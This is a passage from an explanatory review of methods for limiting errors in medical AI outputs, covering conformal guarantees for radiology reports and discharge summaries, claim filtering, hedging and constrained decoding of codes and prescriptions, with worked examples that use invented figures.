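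The test also favours the method, because GREEN both produces the uncertainty score and grades the reports. With GREEN as the grader, the correlation between uncertainty and quality was −0.53 for one model, while a simple comparison of wording reached −0.39. With a different grader, RadCliQ, the figures were −0.41 and −0.37, a much smaller advantage. For X-rays showing a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), one of the most urgent findings on a chest X-ray, the correlation with GREEN was only −0.08, which made the score almost useless. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too few of these cases in training.

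Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, add a guarantee about the reports that the system releases. The developer collects X-rays that already have a radiologist's report and splits them into two parts. On one part, the developer trains a small classifier to predict whether a generated report is good, using signals such as agreement among samples. The other part is the calibration set, which shows how often bad reports get high predictions. Each new report j then gets a p-value:

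pⱼ = (1 + number of bad calibration reports that score at least as high as report j) ÷ (number of calibration reports + 1)

The system sorts the m new reports by p-value and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ α × k ÷ m

It releases those k reports and withholds the rest. Suppose there are 499 calibration reports and 100 new ones, α is 10%, and the largest such k is 40, with a p-value of 0.04. This means that 19 bad calibration reports scored at least as high as the 40th new report. Bad reports with scores that high make up about 4% of all reports, so the developer should expect about four among the 100 new ones. Four bad reports out of 40 released is 10%, the chosen limit. In general,

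expected share of bad reports among those released ≤ α

This is an average over many calibration sets and batches, so the share in a particular hospital's batch can be higher.

In their X-ray test, the share of bad reports stayed within the limit, and about 500 reference reports were enough for the system to release a useful number of generated reports. But the definition of "good" was lenient. A program called CheXbert converted each report into 14 yes-or-no labels, and a generated report counted as good if at least 12 matched the radiologist's. A report that missed a pneumothorax but got everything else right would pass. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert can disagree with human judges and suggest repeating the work with human labels.

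### Offering several drafts

A system can also release several drafts, with a stated probability that at least one is acceptable. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, do this in a loop:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The software discards the draft if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set, and otherwise adds it.
3. The software estimates its confidence that the set contains an acceptable draft. It stops if the confidence is high enough or the sampling budget has run out, and otherwise returns to the first step.

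The three thresholds (for quality, similarity and stopping) come from Learn-then-Test, which gives this guarantee:

P[P(the set contains an acceptable draft) ≥ 1 − ε] ≥ 1 − δ

The method worked as intended on MIMIC-CXR, where a draft counted as acceptable if all 14 CheXbert labels matched the radiologist's report. Gui and colleagues object that somebody still has to identify the acceptable draft. A radiologist who has to check ten drafts against an image might well prefer to write the report.

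*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) tested such sets against radiologists' judgement. MedGemma, Google's medical model, wrote ten drafts for each of 97 X-rays, and two radiologists compared all 970 drafts with the images. They recorded whether each of 12 kinds of finding, such as pneumothorax or fluid around the lungs, was relevant to the case and whether the draft had it right, wrong or missing. A draft was acceptable if it got every relevant finding right, and 39.4% did.

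The radiologists also applied these criteria to the original reports and judged 30 of the 97 unacceptable. This undermines any measure that treats the original as correct, because a draft loses marks for including a real finding that the original left out. The CheXbert score in this study did not correlate positively with the radiologists' verdicts (−0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero). GREEN correlated much better, at 0.70. The CheXbert score differed from the label-matching rules in the two earlier papers, but the result casts doubt on guarantees that rely on CheXbert.

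The researchers used CheXbert on 196 other X-rays to calibrate conformal language modelling and a later method, SCOPE-Gen, which two of the researchers had helped develop. They then used the radiologists' verdicts to check how often the sets contained an acceptable draft. The ranges cover two versions of each method.

| Method | Target set coverage | Average number of drafts in the set | Observed set coverage |
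|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal language modelling | 70% | 9.6 to 9.9 | 75 to 76% |
| SCOPE-Gen | 70% | 4.7 to 5.0 | 67 to 68% |
| Conformal language modelling | 55% | 8.1 to 10.0 | 67 to 77% |
| SCOPE-Gen | 55% | 2.0 to 2.2 | 53 to 54% |

Conformal language modelling met its targets by returning nearly every draft. SCOPE-Gen returned far fewer but fell slightly short of its targets. If each draft independently had a 39.4% chance of being acceptable, five drafts would include an acceptable one 92% of the time, and ten would do so 99% of the time. In the test, only 77% of the X-rays had an acceptable draft among their ten, so no choice of thresholds could have produced a 90% guarantee from those drafts.

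Calibrating on the radiologists' own verdicts did not solve the problem. Conformal language modelling found usable thresholds in only 3 to 6 of 100 random splits, with 77 X-rays for calibration and a 70% target. The study is small, and its 97 X-rays were the ones the radiologists had time to finish, not a random sample.

### Flagging or deleting a sentence

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also score single sentences. A program called RadGraph extracts the body parts and observations from each sentence, and labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. The sentence's uncertainty is the share of these items that are missing from a sampled report or labeled differently there, averaged over the samples. If a sentence contains "effusion, present" and "left lung", a sampled report with only "left lung" contributes 0.5 to the average.

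For one model, the sentence with the highest uncertainty was also the least accurate in 82.9% of reports. Some of these matches would occur by chance because a report has only a few sentences, but the most uncertain sentence still seems a sensible place for a radiologist to start checking. Low uncertainty was much less informative. The sentence with the lowest uncertainty was the most accurate in only 59.1% of reports, because the model repeated some invented findings in most of its samples. The score also can't detect omissions, since it only rates sentences the model wrote.

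Quach and colleagues go further by keeping only sentences whose confidence is above a threshold, calibrated so that, with a chosen probability, all the kept sentences are acceptable. For X-rays, however, a sentence counted as acceptable if it shared enough words, in the same order, with a sentence in the radiologist's report. The required score was 0.4 out of 1. "There is a pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" share three of their four words and score 0.75, so a sentence with the opposite meaning could pass.

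### Deleting single claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which filters a draft claim by claim. A language model splits the draft into claims, software scores each one and deletes those with low scores, and the language model joins the rest into a new text. The scoring method that worked best in the paper's tests was to sample five more answers to the same question and count how many contained the claim.

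To set the threshold, people label every claim in n drafts as true or false. The strictness each draft needs depends on its most convincing error:

rᵢ = the highest score of any false claim in draft i

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of r₁, …, rₙ

For a new draft, the system keeps only the claims that score above q, and the usual conformal argument gives

P(every claim that remains is true) ≥ 1 − α

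The tests were not medical and used only 50 questions from each of three datasets. Short biographies were the hardest case for GPT-4, with only about a quarter to a third free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% but removed about half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

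Filtering has removed more from medical answers. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered GPT-3.5's answers to health questions. With a 90% guarantee, filtering by the agreement score kept an average of only 24% of the claims, while a learned combination of four scores kept 39%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, also found in its analysis of scoring methods that the quality of the scores is critical.

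Cherian and colleagues also tried fixing the amount of text and letting the guarantee vary. Their system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability that everything it kept is true. These probabilities, mostly between 50 and 85%, were well calibrated. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee meant deleting almost the whole answer. A 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it, which would give a patient a readable answer with roughly a one in three chance of containing a false claim.

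Another option is to allow a few false claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which includes experiments on medical questions, considers limiting the share of false claims among those kept. This is harder to calibrate, because a stricter filter does not always lower that share. If a text has four true claims and one false one, deleting a true claim raises the false share from 20% to 25%.

### A discharge summary with five claims

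Suppose a model drafts a discharge summary for the GP of a woman who had pneumonia. The software samples ten more summaries and scores each claim in the draft by how many of them contain it. The hospital wants a 90% guarantee and has 19 labelled summaries. It takes the highest score of any false claim in each labelled summary, and q is the 18th smallest of those 19 scores. In this invented example, q is 6 out of 10.

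| Claim in the draft | Samples that contain it | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had pneumonia in the right lung | 10 of 10 | Yes | Kept |
| Her fever settled after two days of antibiotics | 9 of 10 | Yes | Kept |
| Bacteria grew in her blood cultures | 5 of 10 | No | Deleted |
| A CT scan showed a 9 mm nodule in the left lung, and she needs another scan in three months | 4 of 10 | Yes | Deleted |
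| She has a GP appointment next week | 8 of 10 | Yes | Kept |

All three remaining claims are true, so the summary meets the guarantee. But the nodule could be an early cancer, and the GP now has no reason to order the scan, which makes the summary less safe than the draft with the false claim about blood cultures.

The nodule scored low because agreement measures how often the model mentions a finding, not how likely the finding is to be true. The pneumonia appears throughout the patient's record, but the nodule may appear in only one line of a scan report, so a model will often leave it out of a summary. Because the false claim scored higher than the nodule, any threshold that removes the false claim also removes the nodule.

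Deletion can also make a true claim dangerous. Suppose a summary tells a patient to stop the blood thinner warfarin and start another, apixaban. If the filter deletes the instruction to stop warfarin, the patient may take both and bleed. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that a text is correct whenever each of its claims is correct, but this fails when one instruction depends on another.

### What the deleted claims were worth

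An empty answer always satisfies conformal factuality because it contains no false claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that stricter targets can leave fewer claims or an empty response. In medicine, a shorter text can contain fewer false claims and still be less safe, since most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

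Mohri and Hashimoto, and Cherian and colleagues, measured how many claims their filters removed, but this count doesn't measure how much those claims mattered. A claim about a nodule counts the same as one about a routine appointment. The figures suggest that many of the removed claims were true. With the agreement score and the 90% guarantee, the filter removed 76% of the claims, and most of those must have been true unless more than about 38% of the original claims were false.

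A better test would have clinicians review the deleted claims. They could adapt the criteria that Kontogeorgis and colleagues used, which assess whether a finding is relevant separately from whether it is correct. The hospital could then report how many relevant true findings the filter removed for each false claim it caught.

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) instead offers guarantees about retaining important content. The calibration could work much as it does for false claims. Clinicians would mark the important claims in a set of drafts, and the developer would find the lowest score among those claims in each draft. A threshold below most of these lowest scores would keep all the important claims in, say, 90% of new drafts.

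In the discharge summary, that threshold would have to be below 4 out of 10, and the false claim about blood cultures would stay. The hospital cannot satisfy both guarantees on this draft with this score, so somebody has to check the two doubtful claims against the record. Neither guarantee restores a finding that the model left out.

### Marking doubt instead of deleting it

Radiologists often express doubt in their reports with phrases such as "may represent" or "cannot exclude". Some report generators from 2026 learn to do the same. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to connect hedged phrases from radiologists' reports with the parts of the X-ray they describe. They then trained it on about 2,000 examples in which a hedged statement leads to another look at that part of the image. In a final stage, the model received a higher reward when the region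 it had looked at matched its next sentence better than random regions did.

With this approach, the discharge summary would read "possible 9 mm nodule in the left lung, see CT report", so the GP would know what to check. The blood culture claim would also stay, marked as doubtful, so hedging keeps important findings but leaves some false ones in the text.

The evidence that such hedges are reliable is still weak. On MIMIC-CXR, the model of Chen, Yu and colleagues beat CURV, an earlier model that also learned from hedged phrases, on all five automatic measures of clinical content, three of which came from CheXbert. Its CheXbert score was 63 out of 100 when all findings were pooled, but only 14 when each kind of finding had equal weight, so the model probably did badly on the rarer ones. The five measures compare the report with a radiologist's, and do not test whether the statements the model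 hedges are the ones most likely to be wrong.

Some scoring rules also give no credit for hedging. When Kontogeorgis and colleagues calculated their CheXbert score, they treated an uncertain finding as not positive. Under that rule, a report that says "possible pneumothorax" gets the same label as one that never mentions pneumothorax, so a developer who tuned a model to the score would have no reason to prefer flagging an uncertain finding to deleting it.

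## How does constrained decoding rule outputs out?

Constrained decoding stops the model from writing some errors, whereas abstention and claim filtering deal with errors after the model has written them. Constrained decoding suits the parts of a medical output that have a fixed form, such as a billing code, a dose or a field in a prescription record.

### The masking algorithm

The software goes through the same steps for every token:

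1. It keeps track of the text so far.
2. It works out which tokens are allowed. A token is allowed if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws a token from what is left, adds it to the text and starts again.

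The token that ends the text goes through the same check, so the model can stop only when the output is complete. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, give a formula that amounts to

new probability of token t = P(t | text so far) × allowed(t) ÷ Z

where allowed(t) is 1 or 0, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose that in the urgency field of the methotrexate reply, the model gives "routine" a probability of 0.50, "same" (the start of "same day") 0.30 and "emergency" 0.10. The remaining 0.10 is spread over tokens that the rule forbids (all these figures are invented). Z is then 0.90, and the new probabilities are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. The mask removes words like "soon", which the receiving program could not process.

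### Choosing a code from a prefix tree

The simplest constraint is a finite list of permitted outputs. The software stores the list in a prefix tree, also called a trie, in which outputs that begin the same way share a path until they differ. At any point in the tree, only tokens that continue along a branch are allowed.

Suppose the software must record the woman's sore throat with one of three codes from ICD-10-CM, the US version of the international classification of diseases:

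- J02.0, streptococcal pharyngitis;
- J02.9, acute pharyngitis, unspecified;
- J03.90, acute tonsillitis, unspecified.

All three codes start with J. The tree then splits into 02 and 03, and the 02 branch splits again after the decimal point. The table shows one run with invented probabilities and a simplified set of tokens.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
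| (nothing) | J 0.70, R 0.20, others 0.10 | J | J 1 |
| J | 06 0.50, 02 0.30, 03 0.10, others 0.10 | 02, 03 | 02 0.75, 03 0.25 |
| J02 | point 0.99, others 0.01 | point | point 1 |
| J02. | 9 0.72, 0 0.08, others 0.20 | 9, 0 | 9 0.90, 0 0.10 |
| J02.9 | end 0.95, others 0.05 | end | end 1 |

Without the mask, the model would most likely have continued with 06, perhaps to write J06.9, an unspecified infection of the upper airways. The model cannot write that code because it is not on the list. It also cannot write a code that does not exist, which is the usual reason for constraining this field.

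### Patterns, grammars and schemas

A regular expression can cover all possible dates or doses, which are too numerous to list. For example, a pattern can require one to three digits followed by "mg". The software converts the pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads each character. The current state determines which characters may come next. This pattern controls the form of the dose but not its size, so it would accept both "15 mg" and "150 mg", a dangerous dose of methotrexate for arthritis.

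A finite automaton stores only its current state, so it cannot match opening and closing brackets when the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. Matching them requires a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building larger structures out of smaller ones. The automaton for such a grammar also has a stack, which gains a symbol at each opening bracket and loses one at each closing bracket. The text can end only when the stack is empty.

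Grammars are harder to combine with a language model because the two divide text differently. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) explain in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that a grammar works with units such as a name, a number or a bracket, whereas a model's token may contain part of a unit or several at once. For example, a single token might close one field and open the next. Their tool therefore builds a table in advance that lists the sequences of units each token could produce from each state, and consults it during generation.

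According to Park and colleagues, earlier tools took either more than a second per token or more than 30 minutes to prepare each grammar. Their tool prepares a grammar about 18 times faster than the approach they compared it with, and takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. They also found bugs in existing tools, including some that masked tokens the grammar allows. A bug like this could make it impossible to write a permitted drug in a prescription record, and the output would still look valid.

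Most developers write a schema rather than a grammar. The schema is for JSON, a common text format for records made of named fields. It specifies which fields a record must have, what type of value each takes and which values are permitted, and the software turns it into constraints on the tokens. Output can be valid JSON without following the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) distinguishes the company's older "JSON mode", which guarantees only valid JSON, from its newer feature, which enforces the developer's schema.

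According to the documentation for that feature, OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a schema can require a field to come from a list of values, match a regular expression, or stay between a minimum and maximum. A hospital could therefore cap the methotrexate dose at 25 mg. A schema can also offer alternative structures for part of a record, so the hospital could define one for each drug and allow only "weekly" as the frequency for methotrexate. The model could then write "once a day" for other drugs but not for methotrexate.

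OpenAI requires the model to fill every field in the schema. If the patient's record has no dose, a dose field that accepts only numbers forces the model to make one up. Developers can avoid this by also permitting an empty value, which lets the model abstain on that field. The output may still not match the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing, so the receiving program has to check for both.

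### Soft constraints

All of these are hard constraints, because a forbidden token has no chance of appearing. A soft constraint only raises the score of preferred terms. Xu and Bouyarmane mention a speech recognition method that uses a prefix tree this way to favour rare words.

A typical soft constraint adds a bonus b to the logarithm of a preferred word's probability, which multiplies the probability by eᵇ before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a doctor dictates a drug name, and the model gives "metolazone" a probability of 0.60, "methotrexate" 0.20 and all other words a combined 0.20. If methotrexate is on the patient's medication list and gets a bonus of 2, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.65.

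Even with the bonus, the model would still write another word 35% of the time. But medication lists are often out of date, and a hard constraint would prevent the model from recording a drug the patient started last week. A soft constraint is therefore better when the list may be incomplete, and a hard one is better when anything off the list is certainly wrong.

### 74,719 diagnosis codes

Prefix trees work for three codes, but the 2026 release of ICD-10-CM has 74,719, and companies that sell access to closed models limit how many values a schema can list. OpenAI allows 1,000 across the whole schema, or 1.3% of the codes. It also limits the values in any field that lists more than 250 to 15,000 characters in total, and all the names and values in a schema to 120,000. The full set of codes would exceed the 120,000-character limit too, since even at three characters each they would total 224,157.

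Google's limit is less clear. Google Cloud's *Structured output* warns that lists with many values can cause an error but gives no number. Xu and Bouyarmane put the limit at about 120. A user on Google's developer forum reported the same figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Max number of enums in response Schema for structured output* ("enum" is the programming term for a list of permitted values). In another thread, *Error with too many enums in structured output*, a user reported that a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash failed with about 100 values. Both models are older, and neither report is an official limit. For Anthropic, Xu and Bouyarmane infer a limit of about 200 values from a 180-second cap on preparing a schema.

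One reason for such limits is that general-purpose tools treat a list as if it were a complicated pattern. They convert it into a finite automaton in which every state has an entry for each of 256 possible characters. A list of 2,000 names of 30 characters each needs about 15 million entries. The standard method also checks the model's whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, against the automaton at every step.

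The trie automaton, which Xu and Bouyarmane developed at Amazon, does this work in advance. It uses a prefix tree of single characters. Because so many ICD-10-CM codes begin the same way, the tree has only about 19 nodes for every 100 characters in the list. The software goes through the tree once, searching for the model's tokens with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, a 1975 method for finding many strings in a text at once. At each node, it stores the tokens that fit on a path from there, including those that span several characters. During generation, it only has to look up the stored set.

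Xu and Bouyarmane compared it with two widely used tools, using made-up lists of software functions and the vocabulary of Qwen3-8B.

| | Trie automaton | XGrammar | LLGuidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing 1,000 values | 33 ms | 75 ms | 3 ms |
| Preparing 10,000 values | 40 ms | 239 ms | 24 ms |
| Finding the allowed tokens, per step (10,000 values) | 0.65 µs | 5.9 µs | 141 µs |

Preparing a list of 100,000 values took 67 milliseconds with the trie automaton and 2.7 seconds with XGrammar. Even with XGrammar, a hospital that runs its own model could therefore constrain its output to the full list of ICD-10-CM codes, since each new release would need only a few seconds of preparation. The trie automaton's speed matters more when the list changes with every patient.

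The trie automaton's speed advantage over XGrammar is larger when a system handles many requests at once. With 256 simultaneous requests and 1,000 permitted values, the trie automaton completed 219 requests a second, compared with 7.5 for XGrammar. With one request at a time, the figures were 4.4 and 2.9. Part of the difference comes from how vLLM, the software that ran the model, handles XGrammar, so the difference may be smaller with other software.

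On the full ICD-10-CM list, a system that included the trie automaton returned a code in about two seconds, while basic constrained decoding ran past its 60-second limit. Every code it returned was valid, but none was correct. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute the errors to the model. They also prove that their method gives the same output probabilities as a finite automaton, so it can make coding faster but not more accurate than other masking methods.

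A hospital that uses a closed model can't use the trie automaton unless the vendor adopts it. The hospital could instead have the model choose a group of codes and then a code within that group. Xu and Bouyarmane show that this works best when the number of groups is about the square root of the number of codes. For ICD-10-CM, that would be 274 groups of at most 274 codes, well under OpenAI's limit of 1,000 values if each choice has its own schema. Real disease categories differ in size, so some would need a third step. If the model chooses the wrong group, it can no longer choose the right code.

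### How masking distorts the model's preferences

Masking checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can reverse which of two valid outputs is more likely.

Suppose the permitted codes are now only J03.90 (tonsillitis) and R50.9 (fever, unspecified). For the first token, the model gives J a probability of 0.6 and R 0.4. After J, it puts most of the probability on the rest of J06.9, which is not on the list, and only 0.05 on the rest of J03.90. After R, it puts 0.9 on the rest of R50.9.

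| | J03.90, tonsillitis | R50.9, fever |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a valid ending after it | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the whole code | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Share of the model's own valid outputs | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| Share with masking | 60% | 40% |

If the model wrote freely and the software discarded every code not on the list, 92.3% of the remaining codes would be for fever. With masking, 60% are for tonsillitis, because the software draws J without accounting for how unlikely its only allowed ending is, and must then use that ending. If the software always takes the most probable token, it picks tonsillitis every time.

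The distortion has a simple form. The model's own distribution over valid outputs is

P(x) ÷ (total probability of all valid outputs)

whereas masking divides by the sum of the allowed probabilities at every step, which gives

P(x) ÷ W(x), where W(x) = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ

W is 0.05 for the tonsillitis code and 0.9 for the fever code. Masking therefore favours outputs with a low W, those for which it removes the most probability. If W were the same for every valid output, masking would cause no distortion.

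Ye and colleagues prove that for any amount of probability outside the permitted set, there is some model and some set for which the distortion is at least a certain size. This minimum grows with the probability outside the set. The result is narrower than their description of the bias as universal. If the model already writes only valid outputs, masking changes nothing.

### Correcting the distortion

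For a short list, the software can compute the model's probability for each complete option and choose one at random in proportion to those probabilities. In the example, this gives exactly 7.7% and 92.3%. This method is practical for three urgency levels or a patient's ten medications, but not for 74,719 codes or the millions of names in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

DISC is a method proposed for long lists. The software generates a code with ordinary masking, multiplies the Z values along the way to get W, and accepts the code with probability W. If it rejects the code, it starts again. In the example, masking produces the tonsillitis code 60% of the time, and the software accepts 5% of those, or 3% of all attempts. Masking produces the fever code 40% of the time, and the software accepts 90% of those, or 36% of all attempts. Tonsillitis therefore makes up 3/39 of the accepted codes,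 or 7.7%, which is the correct share.

The software accepts 39% of attempts, so it needs 2.6 on average. Generating without a mask and discarding the invalid outputs would have the same acceptance rate. DISC has the advantage when most attempts fail, because it can stop after a fixed number of attempts, draw the same number of new codes and choose one in proportion to W. The result is slightly biased but always valid, and the bias shrinks as the number of attempts grows. If valid outputs had only 1% of the model's probability, removing the bias completely would take an average of 100 attempts, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary answer.

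Ye and colleagues report that their system outperformed masking with a prefix tree on all 20 of their datasets, which covered general tasks such as finding documents and checking facts. It was also up to 8.5 times faster. They attribute the speed to a separate change, in which the software keeps the permitted outputs in a sorted list on the graphics processor and checks only the model's most probable tokens against it.

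A developer can also reduce the distortion by training the model on the permitted outputs, as Ye and colleagues suggest, so that less probability falls outside the set. Listing the permitted outputs in the prompt should have a similar effect. Whichever correction a hospital uses, it could record W as a possible uncertainty score. A W of 0.05 means that the model gave most of its probability to forbidden outputs, which may mean that the right answer is missing from the list. Someone would need to test how well W identifies errors before relying on it.

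### AMIE's structured management plans

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed clinical design, a Google research system called AMIE. AMIE interviews patients by text chat over several visits and plans their tests and treatment. It has two agents, both built on Google's Gemini models. The dialogue agent talks to the patient and keeps a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan. The system uses constrained decoding in the management agent, which writes the plan from clinical guidelines.

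The management agent has access to 627 guideline documents, too many for the model to read at once. For each case, it writes up to five search queries and retrieves about six documents, which are often 30 to 50 pages long. It then drafts four plans and merges them into one. Liévin and colleagues aimed for a response within a minute so that the plan would keep up with the conversation.

A JSON schema fixes the structure of each plan. The developers define the structure in Python code, and software converts it into constraints on the tokens. The schema also goes into the prompt, which tells the model what structure to expect. It requires these steps in order:

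1. Analyse the patient: assess the symptoms, the medical history and the overall clinical picture.
2. Set objectives: state the main goals of treatment.
3. Plan and cite: list the tests, treatments and follow-up, with citations to the guidelines.

Because the schema puts the analysis first, the plan can draw on it. If the plan came first, the analysis would be a justification written afterwards. The model completes all the steps in one request, so it processes the long guidelines only once per draft.

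The constraints also make citations match a fixed format or set of values. The software builds the schema for each case from the guidelines it has just retrieved, so it can limit citations to those documents and prevent the model from inventing a source. The schema also guarantees that the dialogue agent receives a plan it can read. Liévin and colleagues chose constraints because a prompt alone can't guarantee either result.

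A study compared the whole AMIE system with 21 primary care doctors in 100 simulated cases with patient actors. Specialists rated AMIE's plans at least as highly as the doctors', but the comparison doesn't show how much the constraints contributed. AMIE got favourable ratings for citing guidelines for its treatments in 100% of cases at every visit, and for choosing treatments that agreed with the guidelines in 91 to 97%. The schema can enforce a citation, but it cannot check that the cited guideline supports the treatment.

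The reasoning steps have the same weakness. The schema ensures that an analysis of the patient comes before the plan, but Liévin and colleagues found that these hidden steps could contain errors. They suggest adding components that check the reasoning and each citation while the system runs, which would require more computation and a longer wait. They do not consider AMIE ready for use with real patients.

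## Does a valid output mean a correct one?

An output is valid if it has the required form, supported if the source contains the output's claims, and clinically correct if it is true of the patient and safe to act on. Constrained decoding guarantees only that the output is valid.

Suppose software has to extract the methotrexate prescription from a record that reads "methotrexate 15 mg once a week, folic acid 5 mg once a week". These invented outputs show that an output can have some of the three properties but not others.

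| Output | Valid | Supported | Clinically correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate, 15 mg, weekly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without the closing bracket | No | Yes | Yes |
| Methotrexate, 5 mg, weekly | Yes | No | No |
| Methotrexate, 15 mg, weekly, when a specialist has since cut the dose to 10 mg | Yes | Yes | No |

The 5 mg dose belongs to the folic acid, but it is a plausible number in the right field and would pass a rule that caps methotrexate at 25 mg. In the last row, the model copied the record accurately, but the record was out of date, so checking the output against it would not reveal the error.

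### What enforcement fixes

*Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested validity on 70 admission notes from a hospital in Taiwan. The models had to improve the wording of each note without adding, deleting or changing any clinical fact. They returned a JSON record with four fields: the revised note, a list of changes, a list of missing or unclear information, and a list of safety concerns.

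The researchers ran three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a desktop computer. Each model processed every note three times with the schema only in the prompt and three times with the software also enforcing it, for a total of 1,260 runs.

| Model | Valid at first attempt, prompt only | Valid at first attempt, enforced | Median share of the note's numbers kept, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
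| Mistral-7B | 74.3 to 78.6% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Med42-8B (medical) | 95.7 to 97.1% | 100% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.1 to 98.6% | 100% | 33.3% |

Retrying did not help Mistral much. In each prompt-only run, 13 to 15 of the 70 notes still had no valid output after a second attempt, and ten notes failed in all three runs. Llama's prompt-only figures look better than they would in practice, because Llama put an introduction before the JSON every time and the researchers' software removed it before checking the record. A program that expected bare JSON would have rejected all of Llama's outputs. Enforcement also got rid of the introductions.

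Enforcement matters more when the required structure is complicated. Schmidt and Cimiano (2025), in *Grammar-constrained decoding for structured information extraction with fine-tuned generative models*, had models turn abstracts of clinical trials into nested records of the patients, drugs, doses and results. Their dataset had 211 abstracts, 104 on type 2 diabetes and 107 on glaucoma, of which they kept 41 for testing. They scored each record with

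F1 = 2 × matching entries ÷ (entries in the model's record + entries in the reference record)

which is 1 for a perfect record and 0 for one with no matches. With a grammar, the average F1 of their best model, Flan-T5-base, rose from 0.062 to 0.413 on diabetes and from 0.045 to 0.470 on glaucoma. They used the same trained models with and without the grammar, so the gain came from the decoding, although they had chosen the training settings that worked best with the grammar.

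The scores without a grammar were so low because one small mistake can make a whole record unreadable. In one example, a larger version of the model opened a field for a p-value and closed it with the tag for an observed result. Most of the text around the mistake was usable, but the software could not parse the record. The larger model was no better at avoiding such mistakes and scored 0.044 on glaucoma without the grammar and 0.490 with it.

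Even at the best of these scores, an F1 of 0.47, fewer than half of the entries in the model's record match the reference if both have the same number of entries. On the glaucoma abstracts, the constrained model scored 0.88 for the year of publication, 0.65 for the dose, 0.45 for the drug and 0.38 for the number of patients in a treatment group. The grammar ensured that each record had a place for the dose, but the model still had to find the right dose in the abstract. These models were very small, with at most a few hundred million parameters in the main tests, and current models would probably extract more facts correctly.

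### Whether the source supports the output

A valid record can still leave out much of the original admission note. The prompt told the models not to change clinical facts, yet under enforcement they typically kept only a third to 70% of the note's numbers, as the last column of the admission notes table shows. Those numbers include doses, test results, vital signs and dates.

Enforcement may have made this worse for Llama. With the prompt alone, its revised notes were typically as long as the originals, but with enforcement they were typically 15% shorter and kept significantly fewer numbers. Yang and colleagues found no clear change in the other two models.

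These counts are only a warning sign, because no clinician checked the notes. The software recognised a number only if it stood apart from any letters, so a model that rewrote "15 mg" as "15mg" would appear to have deleted the dose. Some of the lost numbers may also have been repetitions. But a revised note can omit the patient's potassium level and still satisfy a schema that requires a string of text, so somebody has to check what is missing.

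Some methods constrain the content as well as the form. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni and Zouaq, 2024) uses SNOMED CT, a structured vocabulary (ontology) that records how clinical concepts are related. Their system prompts a model to summarise what a hospital note contains about one concept at a time, such as "electrocardiogram". It uses beam search, which develops several drafts in parallel and keeps the most promising ones.

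The software applies a soft constraint by scoring the new text in each draft every ten tokens. A draft scores higher if it shares pairs of consecutive words with the note or mentions concepts that the ontology links to the one in the prompt. If that concept is "fever", for example, mentioning body temperature would raise a draft's score.

The researchers then had an entailment model judge how well the notes supported 1,000 of the extracted statements. With the ontology method, the average score, which they call groundedness, was 0.90 for both of the small open models they tested. It was 0.83 for both when the software took the most probable token each time, and 0.85 and 0.87 with ordinary beam search. The gain of 0.03 to 0.05 over ordinary beam search is modest for a method that needs many extra passes through the model.

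That gain is also uncertain. The entailment model had no medical training, and no clinician read the summaries. The method favours wording taken from the note, which an entailment model may be more likely to accept whatever its clinical value. In full summaries of a hospital stay, the share of medical concepts that did not appear in the notes fell from 45.7% to 38.0% for one model, and from 45.4% to 43.8% for the other. The share remained high, although some of those concepts may have been reasonable inferences or mistakes by the tagging software.

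Schmidt and Cimiano tried to improve support more directly by adding a mechanism that made their models more likely to copy words from the abstract. This lowered the scores, and they could not determine why. The best version with copying had an F1 of 0.263 on diabetes and 0.272 on glaucoma, compared with 0.413 and 0.470 for the best version without it. Even when copying works, it only ensures that the words appear somewhere in the source, and the 5 mg of folic acid also appears there.

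### Real codes, real trials and the wrong patient

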